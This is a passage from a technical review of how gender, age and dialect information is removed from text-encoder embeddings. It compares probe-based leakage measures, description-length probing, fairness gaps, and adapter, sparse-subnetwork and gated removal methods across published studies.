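| Encoder training | 20 epochs | 15 epochs |
| Encoders trained per result | 5 | 3 |
| Task accuracy | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Gender probe (standard deviation) | 70.4% (2.2) | 69.6% (0.8) |
| Age probe (standard deviation) | 53.6% (3.2) | 42.3% (0.9) |

Reporting the best of five probes instead of their average probably accounts for little of the gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Masoudian and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.9 points for age. If their individual probes varied about that much, reporting the best one would have added roughly a point. The standard deviation would have to be nearly 10 points to produce the whole gap.

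The results for adapters, small trainable networks inserted into a frozen encoder, support the same conclusion. The study that reports the best probe has the lower age score, 37.1% against 42.4%. The two sets of adapters weren't equivalent, since their task accuracies were 87.3% and 92.4%, but reporting the best probe can't explain the lower score because it would raise the score.

Several possible causes remain. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained the encoder for longer, which may have changed what it stored about the tweets' authors. Masoudian and colleagues cut each tweet after 40 tokens, while the other study lists no such limit among its hyperparameters. Each study also sampled 200,000 tweets, and any difference between the samples would affect the smallest age groups most. Separating these causes would require rerunning one study's protocol with the other's settings, changing one at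 a time.

For privacy, the best probe's score is more relevant than the mean score across probes, because an attacker would also keep the best classifier. The best probe should be chosen on validation data, or its score will partly reflect luck. The mean is steadier and better suited to comparing two removal methods within a study.

### How much of the leakage is left

Scores before and after removal can be combined into a simple ratio, which neither study reports:

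share of leakage left = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance).

A value of 0 means the probe performs at chance, and 1 means removal had no effect. For scores below chance, the distance from chance replaces the difference.

Both studies also fine-tuned all of BERT-Base against five adversaries with λ = 1. For age, Hauzenberger and colleagues' probe then scored 31.4%, so the share left is (31.4 − 20)/(53.6 − 20) = 34%. The same calculation gives very different shares for the other results.

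| Attribute | Study | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Hauzenberger and colleagues | 53.6% | 31.4% | 34% |
| Age | Masoudian and colleagues | 42.3% | 31.3% | 51% |
| Gender | Hauzenberger and colleagues | 70.4% | 52.3% | 11% |
| Gender | Masoudian and colleagues | 69.6% | 59.8% | 50% |

Two runs of nominally the same method gave almost identical scores for age after removal, although their scores before removal differed. For gender, the runs started from the same score, but one left a ninth of the leakage and the other left half. Many claims that one method beats another are based on smaller differences than this.

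The ratio above is based on accuracy, so it can overstate how much information about the attribute remains. If a probe is right 70% of the time on two equal groups, with errors spread evenly between them, its answers carry 0.12 bits about the attribute. If removal lowers its accuracy to 60%, the ratio is one half, but the answers carry only 0.03 bits, about a quarter as much as before.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

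A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates with a threshold. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer, so it can also use nonlinear combinations of the coordinates. An attribute can therefore appear guarded when tested with a linear probe but not when tested with a nonlinear one.

In a simple example, an embedding has two coordinates, each +1 or −1. The signs always match for women and always differ for men, and the two possible patterns within each group are equally common. The average embedding is therefore (0, 0) for both groups. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns zero weights and gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. A network with a hidden layer can learn to compare the signs and classify everyone correctly.

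Some removal methods make the groups' averages equal, which defeats linear probes but may leave nonlinear patterns in place. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) points out that nonlinear predictors can still recover the attribute after such linear methods, and describes preventing this as largely an open problem.

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared nine probe designs on embeddings before any removal. On tweets labelled by dialect, the linear probe scored 84.8% and the eight nonlinear probes scored between 87.0% and 87.9%. On biographies labelled by gender, the linear probe scored 96.6% and the nonlinear probes between 97.8% and 98.0%. Changing the number of hidden layers, their width or the activation function hardly affected the scores.

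A linear probe misses little before removal, but it misses more after iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses. After projection, a nonlinear probe still scored 86.7% on the tweets, against 87.9% before. A linear probe is therefore a poor test of a method designed to defeat linear classifiers. Even a nonlinear probe gives only a lower bound on the information left, as Shen and colleagues say of their own scores, because a better classifier might find more.

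### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how hard the attribute was to find. One probe may reach 80% after a hundred examples and another only after thousands. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort together with the quality of the predictions.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the embeddings *h*₁, …, *h_n*. Only Alice has the labels *z*₁, …, *z_n*, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe at first, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

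The *online code* does this indirectly. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With blocks that end at *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t_S* = *n*, the total length is

*L*_online = *t*₁ · log₂ *K* − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ *p_i*(*z_j* | *h_j*),

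where *p_i* is the probe trained on the first *t_i* texts. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data.

Suppose there are 10,000 tweets, half by men and half by women. Sending the gender labels without a probe takes 10,000 bits. With one embedding, a probe reaches 80% accuracy after 100 tweets. If its probabilities are well calibrated, each later label takes 0.72 bits, for a total of about 7,250 bits. With another embedding, the probe learns nothing from the first 5,000 tweets and then also reaches 80%, for a total of about 8,610 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but gender is much easier to find in the first embedding.

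Their second method, the *variational code*, prices the probe directly:

*L*_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_j log₂ *p*_θ(*z_j* | *h_j*).

Here α is a distribution over the probe's parameters that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β is from α, and so how many bits it takes to describe the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels using the probe. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times.

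Voita and Titov tested both codes on vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model. In one task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech. In a control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so the probe could succeed only by memorising words. On the lowest layer of vectors, the probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the random one, which would suggest that the vectors encode random tags better than grammar. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while code length always ranked them correctly.

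The control task has a counterpart in PAN16, where a probe may learn to recognise individual authors instead of how an age group writes. Recognising authors would take many examples and produce a long code, whereas a probe should learn a general pattern in how older people write from fewer examples.

The usual summary is the compression ratio, *n* · log₂ *K* divided by the code length. This ratio can mislead when groups are unequal. With an 80/20 split, a code that uses only the group sizes and ignores the embeddings needs 0.72 bits per label, so the ratio is 1.39 even without leakage. A fairer baseline is the length of that code, *n* · *H(z)*. Like an adversary's loss, the average saving relative to this baseline gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between embeddings and labels, so a long code doesn't prove that the information is absent. A long code also doesn't protect against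 an attacker with many labelled texts, for whom the final accuracy matters more.

### Whether a probe's success carries over to new texts

Elazar and Goldberg thought an attacker would do worst by training a probe on the encoder's own tweets, because the adversary had tried to remove the attribute from those embeddings. In their more realistic test, which used 166,000 unseen tweets, the race probe's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, so removal had worked slightly better on the tweets used for it than on others. But the new tweets came from the same corpus, and the same statistical model had labelled their dialect, so the test does not show how well removal would work on texts from other sources.

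A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* that such probes don't generalise. They distinguished correlations that hold in most contexts, such as phrases like "as a mother", from those that hold only within one sample or domain and those that arise by chance in a finite dataset. A probe can use all three kinds, but only the first would affect decisions everywhere.

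Barrett and colleagues repeated the PAN16 experiments on gender and on age split into two groups. They set aside 10,000 tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data and then applied the trained probes to other collections. One was a new set of 49,600 tweets by 100 people, which they gathered and labelled the same way as PAN16. All test sets had groups of equal size, so chance accuracy is 50%.

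| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, other authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets, 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| CrowdFlower tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

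The most striking drop is for age without an adversary, from 67.9% on PAN16 to about 51% or less everywhere else. The probe can't have reached 67.9% by memorising authors, because the test authors were new to it. But 10,000 tweets may represent only a few dozen people, so the score could depend heavily on which people were included.

People found no obvious clues to gender in the tweets either. Barrett and colleagues took the tweets for which the probes had predicted gender most confidently and asked 28 people to rate the writers from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman). For the encoder trained without an adversary, men's tweets averaged 4.68 and women's 5.69, a difference that was not significant. The probes also scored about 50% on PAN16 tweets with shuffled labels, but this adds little because any classifier would do the same on random labels.

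A few results fit Barrett and colleagues' conclusion less well. After adversarial training, the age probe did better on blogs than on PAN16. The gender probe scored 52.6% on the new tweets, keeping about two-thirds of its small margin over chance. Barrett and colleagues do not count this result as significant. If the 49,600 tweets were independent, the standard error would be about 0.2 points and 52.6% would be well above chance, but only 100 people wrote them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

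More importantly, they carried over the probe as well as the encoder. If a probe trained on PAN16 fails on hotel reviews, the rule it learned doesn't hold there, but the review embeddings may still reveal gender in some other way that a probe trained on reviews could find. The experiment therefore covers an attacker who has labelled tweets and wants to profile hotel reviewers, but not one who has labelled reviews.

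The two findings are compatible, because Elazar and Goldberg tested race, labelled by dialect, on unseen tweets from the same source, while Barrett and colleagues tested gender and age across sources. Barrett and colleagues say their results don't settle whether the data are biased or whether adversarial training works, and don't affect the original finding that such training sometimes fails to remove an attribute. They object to treating a probe's success on one sample as proof of a general bias, and this objection applies equally to later work that splits PAN16 at random. A first improvement would be to keep each author's texts in a single split. With a second sample, researchers could both test the old probe on it and train a new one.

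### Low leakage and fair decisions

Probe scores don't show whether the task head treats groups equally, so researchers also measure its decisions. The true-positive gap, which Han and colleagues used for sentiment, extends to any number of classes. For task class *y* and a protected attribute with two values, *a* and *b*, it is the difference between the two groups' *true-positive rates*:

GAP_y = | P(ŷ = *y* | *y*, *a*) − P(ŷ = *y* | *y*, *b*) |,

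where ŷ is the predicted class. The word-presence classifier that recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones has a gap of 16.5 points for surgeons. The gaps of all |*Y*| classes combine into a root mean square:

GAP = √( (1/|*Y*|) · Σ_y GAP_y² ).

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Two occupations with gaps of 16.5 and 5 points have a combined gap of 12.2, slightly above their plain average of 10.8. Small occupations count as much as large ones, which makes the measure noisy. In Shen and colleagues' training data, 88 of 911 rappers are women. If the proportions are the same in the test data, the test data include about 34 female rappers, and one more correct answer raises that group's true-positive rate by 3 points. Because the formula squares the gaps, these chance differences don't cancel out.

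Elazar and Goldberg prove that when every combination of task label and attribute is equally common, fully guarding the attribute guarantees equal true-positive rates across groups. Removal is seldom complete, so in practice it matters whether reducing leakage also reduces the gap in those rates.

Shen and colleagues tested this in 2022 with eight ways of training a classifier. They used the DIAL tweets, with sentiment as the task and the same 80–20 skew between sentiment and dialect as in earlier work, and the biographies with 28 occupations. They kept a pretrained encoder fixed (DeepMoji for the tweets, BERT-Base for the biographies), trained two layers on top of it, and then trained a nonlinear probe on the output of those layers. The table gives averages over five runs, with the probe's score in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

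| Training | Tweets: probe | Tweets: gap | Biographies: probe | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Nullspace projection | 86.7 | 14.4 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Attribute given to the classifier | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Resampling the training data | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| Reweighting the training loss | 85.7 | 9.9 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
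| Contrastive, across all classes | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within each class | 80.1 | 15.9 | 84.9 | 14.8 |

Shen and colleagues propose two contrastive methods, which train the layers to mix the embeddings of different groups. The version that works across all classes had by far the lowest probe scores. On the tweets, it also cut the gap by more than two-thirds. On the biographies, it removed nearly half the leakage but barely changed the gap. In contrast, the classifier that received the attribute as an additional input had one of the smallest gaps on both datasets because its training balanced the groups, even though a probe could always recover the attribute from its embeddings.

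Resampling and reweighting gave similar results, reducing the gap with almost no effect on leakage. No method lowered task accuracy much. On the tweets, every method beat task-only training by 1 to 4 points, and on the biographies all eight scored between 81.7% and 83.7%.

Shen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies between low leakage and small gaps, and conclude that the two have little or no linear relationship. The individual comparisons in the table are stronger evidence than these coefficients. To calculate the coefficients, they fitted a normal distribution to the results for each of five families of methods and drew 20,000 random points from each, which adds no data to the 40 classifiers trained per dataset. The coefficients also depend on which methods they included, and one of those methods leaks everything by design.

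Each method's settings were also chosen to combine high accuracy with a small gap on the development data, not to minimize leakage. Even the lowest probe score on the biographies is 26 points above chance. Scores as high as 98% before removal suggest that these texts, like those in the scrubbing experiments, still contained explicit markers of gender. The experiment shows that partial removal from heavily gendered texts can leave decisions as unequal as before, but it doesn't contradict the guarantee for complete removal from balanced data.

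Masoudian and colleagues (2024) measured the true-positive gap of their own models and also concluded that removing an attribute does not necessarily narrow that gap. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that this kind of independence should not be surprising. They show that a model can perform unequally without associating protected attributes with value-laden terms, such as slurs or prestigious job titles, and can also make those associations without performing unequally.

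*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) reports a similar mismatch between bias measured in 19 pretrained language models and bias in their later applications. Those models were trained on the application between the two measurements, which could weaken the link. Shen and colleagues measured leakage and decisions in the same trained classifier, where they had expected a closer connection.

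## Removal in adapters and sparse subnetworks

Training a whole encoder against an adversary changes it permanently, because the task and the removal share the same parameters. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, see this as a drawback, since some inputs need gender information. A search engine should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO, but not when someone asks about the earliest symptoms of pregnancy. Translation raises a similar problem, and *Dual Debiasing* (2025) describes a method that removes stereotypes from a language model while keeping factual gender information.

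An organisation could keep the original encoder alongside the retrained one, but each further attribute doubles the number of versions. Covering every combination of gender and age removal already takes four copies of BERT-Base, or about 440 million parameters in total. The alternative is to train a smaller set of extra parameters that performs the removal and can be switched off.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small network inserted into each layer of an encoder whose own parameters stay fixed. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, proposed the usual form for text. The adapter takes the vector *u* that the layer has computed, maps it to a shorter vector, applies a nonlinear function ψ, maps the result back to the original length and adds it to *u*:

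adapter(*u*) = *u* + *W*_up · ψ(*W*_down · *u*).

The short vector in the middle is the bottleneck. At the start of training, the adapter passes *u* on almost unchanged, so the encoder behaves as it did before. Houlsby and colleagues found that training can fail if the adapter changes *u* too much at the start. With a bottleneck of 384, half the length of BERT-Base's vectors, an adapter has 590,976 parameters. Across the twelve layers, that adds up to about 7.1 million, or 6.5% of the encoder's parameter count.

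The simplest way to remove an attribute with adapters is to train them on the task and against an adversary at the same time. The gradient-reversal update is the same as for a full encoder, but it changes only the adapters' parameters. Taking these adapters out restores the pretrained encoder but also discards what they learned about the task. To switch off only the attribute removal, one has to train it separately from the task.

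### DAM: separate adapters joined by a fusion layer

Lauscher, Lueken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, had already trained adapters to reduce gender bias in BERT and stacked task adapters on top of them. Kumar and colleagues point out that the task adapter then depends on the debiasing adapter, so neither works alone.

Kumar and colleagues place the adapters side by side in a design they call DAM (Debiasing with Adapter Modules). In each transformer block, a task adapter and one removal adapter per attribute receive the same vector *u* and output *v_t*, *v*₁, …, *v_k*. A fusion layer compares *u* with these outputs to compute positive weights that sum to 1, then returns the weighted sum of the outputs. Training has three stages, and the encoder stays fixed throughout.

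1. Train the task adapter on the task loss.
2. Train each removal adapter on the reversed gradient of its own adversary, without any task loss.
3. Freeze all the adapters and train the fusion layer on the task loss and the adversaries' losses together.

Afterwards, using the task adapter alone gives the model without removal, and using the fusion layer's output gives the model with removal. The table shows results for BERT-Base, averaged over three runs. The probe columns show the balanced accuracy of the best of five probes, where chance is 50%.

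| Training | BIOS, task | BIOS, gender probe | FDCL18, task | FDCL18, dialect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole encoder, no adversary | 85.1% | 67.2% | 84.8% | 95.9% |
| Whole encoder, adversary | 84.2% | 58.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| Single adapters, no adversary | 84.8% | 67.8% | 82.3% | 95.9% |
| Single adapters, adversary | 84.4% | 60.9% | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| DAM | 84.9% | 58.9% | 84.8% | 73.5% |

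DAM removed more protected information than single adapters trained on both objectives, and about as much as retraining the whole encoder. It lost no task accuracy, but probes still recovered dialect far better than chance.

On PAN16, Kumar and colleagues removed gender, age in five groups, or both. Chance is 50% for gender and 20% for age.

| Training | Attribute removed | Task | Gender probe | Age probe |
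|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapters | None | 92.3% | 70.0% | 42.9% |
| DAM | Gender | 92.3% | 52.8% | 28.1% |
| DAM | Age | 92.1% | 59.2% | 21.2% |
| DAM | Both | 92.4% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
| Single adapters | Both | 89.9% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Whole encoder | Both | 92.4% | 52.0% | 27.4% |

Kumar and colleagues credit the separate adapters with preventing catastrophic forgetting, in which learning to remove one attribute undoes the removal of another. The evidence for this is thin, because the whole encoder's age score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 5.4 points) and single adapters removed both attributes as well as DAM did. DAM's task accuracy was 2.5 points higher than that of the single adapters.

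It is also unclear how much the removal adapters contribute. On a sample of test texts, the fusion layer gave the task adapter a weight close to 1 and the removal adapters weights barely above 0, even though the task adapter alone leaks as much as an ordinary encoder. The fusion layer may do much of the removal itself. The 24.8 million trainable parameters listed for DAM are exactly the number needed for the output layers, the adversaries and a fusion layer with three 768 × 768 matrices per block. Such a layer can transform the adapters' outputs before adding them up, and it trains against the adversaries. Training a fusion layer on the task adapter alone would test this explanation. The 24.8 million excludes the frozen adapters. With the task adapter's 14 million parameters included, DAM adds about a third of the encoder's size.

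### ModDiffy: sparse changes to the encoder's own parameters

Hauzenberger and colleagues add no new layers. Their method, ModDiffy, stores the removal as changes to existing parameters. The encoder with removal uses θ + δ, where θ is the encoder's original parameters and δ is a vector of the same length that is mostly zeros. Leaving out δ switches the removal off. They call δ a subnetwork. The sparse difference vector comes from Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, who used it to adapt one model to many tasks with few extra parameters per task.

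Each δ is trained to minimise the sum of three losses:

*L*(δ) = *L*_task(θ + δ) + *L*_removal(θ + δ) + *L*_sparse(δ).

The task loss is the task head's cross-entropy on the changed embeddings. The removal loss comes from either five adversaries behind a gradient reversal layer with λ = 1 or the distribution-matching method described below. The sparsity loss penalises the number of parameters that δ changes.

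That number can't be minimised directly, because it jumps from one whole number to the next and so has no useful gradient. Hauzenberger and colleagues therefore write each entry as δ_j = *m_j* · *w_j*, where *w_j* is the size of the change and *m_j* is a random mask between 0 and 1 that is often exactly 0. Training adjusts a number α_j that controls the mask. With their settings, the probability that *m_j* is not zero is

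σ(log α_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log α_j)),

which is 50% when log α_j is 0 and 1.8% when it is −4. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of changed parameters, and it does have a gradient. They multiply it by 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, so changing all of BERT-Base's 109 million parameters would add about 14 to the loss, and changing 1% would add 0.14. Halfway through training, they keep only the largest changes, up to 1% of the encoder, and continue training those on the task and removal losses.

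Each δ can be trained in parallel with the encoder and task head, or post hoc. In parallel training, every batch first updates the encoder and the head on the task alone, then updates each δ while the encoder stays fixed. This gives the encoder, the head and δ a chance to adjust to one another. In post-hoc training, the encoder and the head finish learning the task first and stay frozen while δ trains, which suits an encoder that is already in use.

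The BERT-Base results below all use adversaries, except in the first row, and average five runs.

| Training | BIOS, task | BIOS, gender probe | FDCL18, task | FDCL18, dialect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole encoder, no removal | 84.1% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Whole encoder | 84.2% | 56.9% | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| Single adapters | 84.6% | 60.8% | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| ModDiffy, post-hoc | 84.5% | 61.6% | 81.3% | 66.0% |
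| ModDiffy, parallel | 84.2% | 53.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% |

On the biographies, parallel training cut gender leakage from 17.2 to 3.7 points with no loss of task accuracy, and did better than retraining the whole encoder. The ranking changed for dialect, where parallel training left more leakage than post-hoc training or adapters. Hauzenberger and colleagues urge caution about the dialect scores because they varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small dataset.

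ModDiffy probably removes more gender information from biographies than DAM. The ModDiffy and DAM studies both tested single adapters with an adversary on BIOS and got almost the same probe score (60.8% and 60.9%), so their other BIOS results should be roughly comparable. On FDCL18, the same baseline scored 65.6% in one study and 78.0% in the other, so the two methods can't be compared there.

### Matching the groups' distributions

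The removal loss can also do without an adversary. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two groups' embeddings are. For groups *A* and *B*, the loss is

MMD² = ‖ (1/|*A*|) Σ_{a∈A} φ(*a*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ_{b∈B} φ(*b*) ‖²,

where φ turns each embedding into a set of features. If φ left the embeddings as they were, the loss would compare only the groups' averages. It would then be 0 for the earlier example in which the signs of two coordinates match for women and differ for men, because both averages are (0, 0).

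Hauzenberger and colleagues instead define φ through Gaussian kernels, which assign a similarity of 1 to identical embeddings and close to 0 to embeddings that are far apart. The loss is the average similarity within *A*, plus that within *B*, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. In the sign example, with the kernel exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/4), the average similarity is 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between them, so the loss is 0.40, which training can reduce.

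MMD avoids the instability of training against an adversary, but it usually left more leakage. The table gives probe scores for BERT-Base, with the adversary's result before the MMD result. The PAN16 columns come from models trained to remove only the attribute shown.

| Training | Gender, BIOS | Dialect, FDCL18 | Gender, PAN16 | Age, PAN16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole encoder | 56.9 / 61.7 | 84.5 / 87.3 | 52.3 / 62.2 | 31.4 / 41.2 |
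| ModDiffy, post-hoc | 61.6 / 64.5 | 66.0 / 91.1 | 57.0 / 66.2 | 31.7 / 46.5 |
| ModDiffy, parallel | 53.7 / 58.8 | 75.4 / 85.5 | 53.0 / 59.3 | 30.1 / 29.9 |

MMD did better only for age on PAN16 with parallel training. It scored 29.9% against 30.1% with the age subnetwork, and 30.1% against 30.2% with separate gender and age subnetworks added together. Both differences are well within the standard deviations of about one point.

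Small groups may partly explain MMD's weaker results. With more than two groups, MMD compares each group with all the others. Only about 1% of the PAN16 tweets come from people aged 65 or over, so roughly half of the 64-tweet batches contain none, and MMD has nothing to match for that group in those batches. An adversary, by contrast, retains what it learned from earlier batches. Group size can't explain the weaker results for gender, where both groups are large.

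A later test of ModDiffy adds little evidence. In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) present a software package that includes a version of ModDiffy. This version matches group averages and relies heavily on code by Hauzenberger and colleagues. They tried it on BERT with nine language tasks but trained no probes. Instead, they measured how strongly the embeddings associated men with mathematics and women with the arts. The average association fell from 0.244 to 0.092, but positive and negative associations cancel in that average. When the signs are ignored, the average fell only to 0.21. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

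### Removing gender and age together

ModDiffy stores each removal as a vector of changes to the encoder's parameters θ, so one can train a subnetwork for gender and another for age, then use θ + δ_gender + δ_age. The changes might interfere, since an encoder's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Hauzenberger and colleagues limit this risk by using the same task head for every subnetwork, which keeps the embeddings compatible. They tested the sum on PAN16 with subnetworks trained using adversaries.

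| Removal | Parallel: task / gender / age | Post-hoc: task / gender / age |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.5 / 70.4 / 53.6 | 93.5 / 70.4 / 53.6 |
| Gender subnetwork | 93.5 / 53.0 / 32.2 | 93.7 / 57.0 / 45.4 |
| Age subnetwork | 93.5 / 53.8 / 30.1 | 93.7 / 63.7 / 31.7 |
| Both subnetworks added | 93.5 / 52.8 / 30.2 | 92.3 / 57.7 / 32.0 |
| One subnetwork trained on both | 93.8 / 52.3 / 28.3 | 93.6 / 52.6 / 30.9 |

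Adding the subnetworks together worked with parallel training, but this was an easy test because either subnetwork alone already removed most of both attributes. The post-hoc results are more informative because each subnetwork left a good deal of information about the other attribute. Their sum removed each attribute about as well as the matching subnetwork did alone, but lowered task accuracy by 1.4 points. Training one subnetwork on both attributes avoided that loss and removed more gender information, but users can't then switch the two removals on or off separately.

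In every case, removing gender also lowered age leakage, and vice versa. DAM showed the same pattern. Hauzenberger and colleagues infer that gender and age are correlated in this dataset. Alternatively, the probes may partly recognise individual authors, in which case hiding who wrote a tweet would hide both traits.

Neither explanation accounts for why removing gender lowered the age score by 21 points in parallel training but only 8 in post-hoc training. The encoder itself may leak less after parallel training, because it learns the task through a head that also has to work with the cleaned embeddings. Probing that encoder with its subnetworks switched off would show whether it does, but the published tables don't include this test.

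*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) reports later experiments that modified language models by adding weight changes trained separately on individual demographic groups. Some of these changes made decisions more equal, while others made them less equal even though accuracy stayed stable.

In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) compute a projection for each attribute that deletes the directions a linear classifier uses. They blend these projections with input-dependent weights and add small trainable modules to recover accuracy. In a film recommender, removing gender, age and occupation together left almost no leakage by their measure, and the model ranked the right film first in 56.1% of cases, against 58.0% without removal. Removing gender alone gave only 39.7%, and it is unclear why removing three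 attributes should reduce accuracy less than removing one. The blend also can't fully explain the low leakage. Its weights add up to 1, so it mostly shrinks the directions that the individual projections delete, and a shrunken coordinate still carries the same information.

Someone also has to decide when to switch removal on, and neither DAM nor ModDiffy was tested on texts that need gender information. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) automates the decision with a detector that estimates whether an input belongs to a minority group and activates a correction if the estimate passes a threshold. Each attribute has its own detector and correction. The detector relies on the attribute being recoverable, so the method aims at fairness, not privacy. The detector also responds to who wrote a text or who it is about, not to whether the task needs that information, so it would not solve the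 pregnancy query problem.

### What the size of a subnetwork says about storage

On PAN16, the gender subnetwork from parallel training changed 0.01% of BERT-Base's parameters, or about 11,000. The age subnetwork changed 1%, about 1.1 million, which was the maximum allowed. This difference could mean that the encoder stores gender in a few places and age in many. Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that age is the more complex attribute for the encoder. Cui and colleagues state that gender is usually predictable from a few components of an embedding and age from many more, but they present no measurement of this.

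The sizes are weak evidence for that conclusion. On BIOS, removing gender from the same encoder required changing 0.27% of its parameters, 27 times as many as on PAN16, so the size depends on the texts and the task as well as the attribute. The gender subnetwork on PAN16, which changed 0.01% of the encoder, also cut age leakage from 33.6 points to 12.2. The age subnetwork changed 1% and cut it to 10.1, so most of the reduction didn't require the larger subnetwork. If parallel training had already made the encoder leak less, the subnetworks' sizes would also understate the total change.

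The location of the changes is just as hard to interpret. The age subnetwork changed 7% of the parameters in the top layer but 0.21% in the bottom one, whereas the BIOS gender subnetwork changed the largest share in the third layer from the bottom. A change near the top can suppress information that lower layers computed, so its location doesn't show where the information came from. Hauzenberger and colleagues also found many changes in the top layer's normalisation parameters. Each of these parameters scales or shifts one coordinate for every text, so a few changes can have a wide effect.

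They also trained each subnetwork five times from different random starting points and found little overlap in the parameters it changed. Many different small sets of changes can apparently hide the same attribute, which is evidence against the attribute being stored in one place.

Reducing biased outputs may not require removing the attribute. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. This weakened the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names.

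## Removal with adjustable gates

DAM and ModDiffy let users switch removal on or off, but not apply it partially. Anyone who wants weaker removal has to train new parameters with a smaller removal weight λ. Recent methods without an adversary, such as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also require retraining, because a weight in the training loss sets the strength. Masoudian and colleagues designed ConGater (Controllable Gate Adapter) so that users can choose the strength after training. Each attribute has one setting, the gate strength ω, which runs from 0 (no removal) to 1 (full removal).

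### From a layer's output to a gate

ConGater places a small network after each transformer block. Like an adapter, the network has a bottleneck. It takes the block's output *u* and computes one number for each coordinate:

*v* = *W*₂ · tanh(*W*₁ · *u* + *b*₁) + *b*₂.

A function called the t-sigmoid, or trajectory sigmoid, turns each number *v_j* into a gate value between 0 and 1:

*g_j* = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + e^(*v_j*)).

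The gate multiplies each coordinate *u_j* of the block's output by *g_j* and passes the product to the next block. A gate can only shrink a coordinate towards zero, whereas an adapter adds a correction to *u* that can move a coordinate in either direction.

At ω = 0 the logarithm is 0, so every gate value is 1 and *u* passes through unchanged. At ω = 1 the logarithm is 1, and the formula becomes the sigmoid σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). For example, if the network outputs *v* = −2 for a coordinate and ω = 0.5, the gate value is 1 − log₂(1.5)/(1 + e^(−2)) = 1 − 0.585/1.135 = 0.48.

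| Network output *v* | Gate at ω = 0 | Gate at ω = 0.5 | Gate at ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

As ω rises, a single block's output moves along a straight line from the original vector to the fully gated one, although Masoudian and colleagues describe the effect of ω as a nonlinear interpolation. With *s* = log₂(ω + 1), the gate value equals (1 − *s*) + *s* · σ(*v*), a weighted average of an open gate and the fully active one. The logarithm determines only how far along the line a given ω places the output. The path through the whole encoder is curved, because each block receives a vector that the gates in earlier blocks have already changed.

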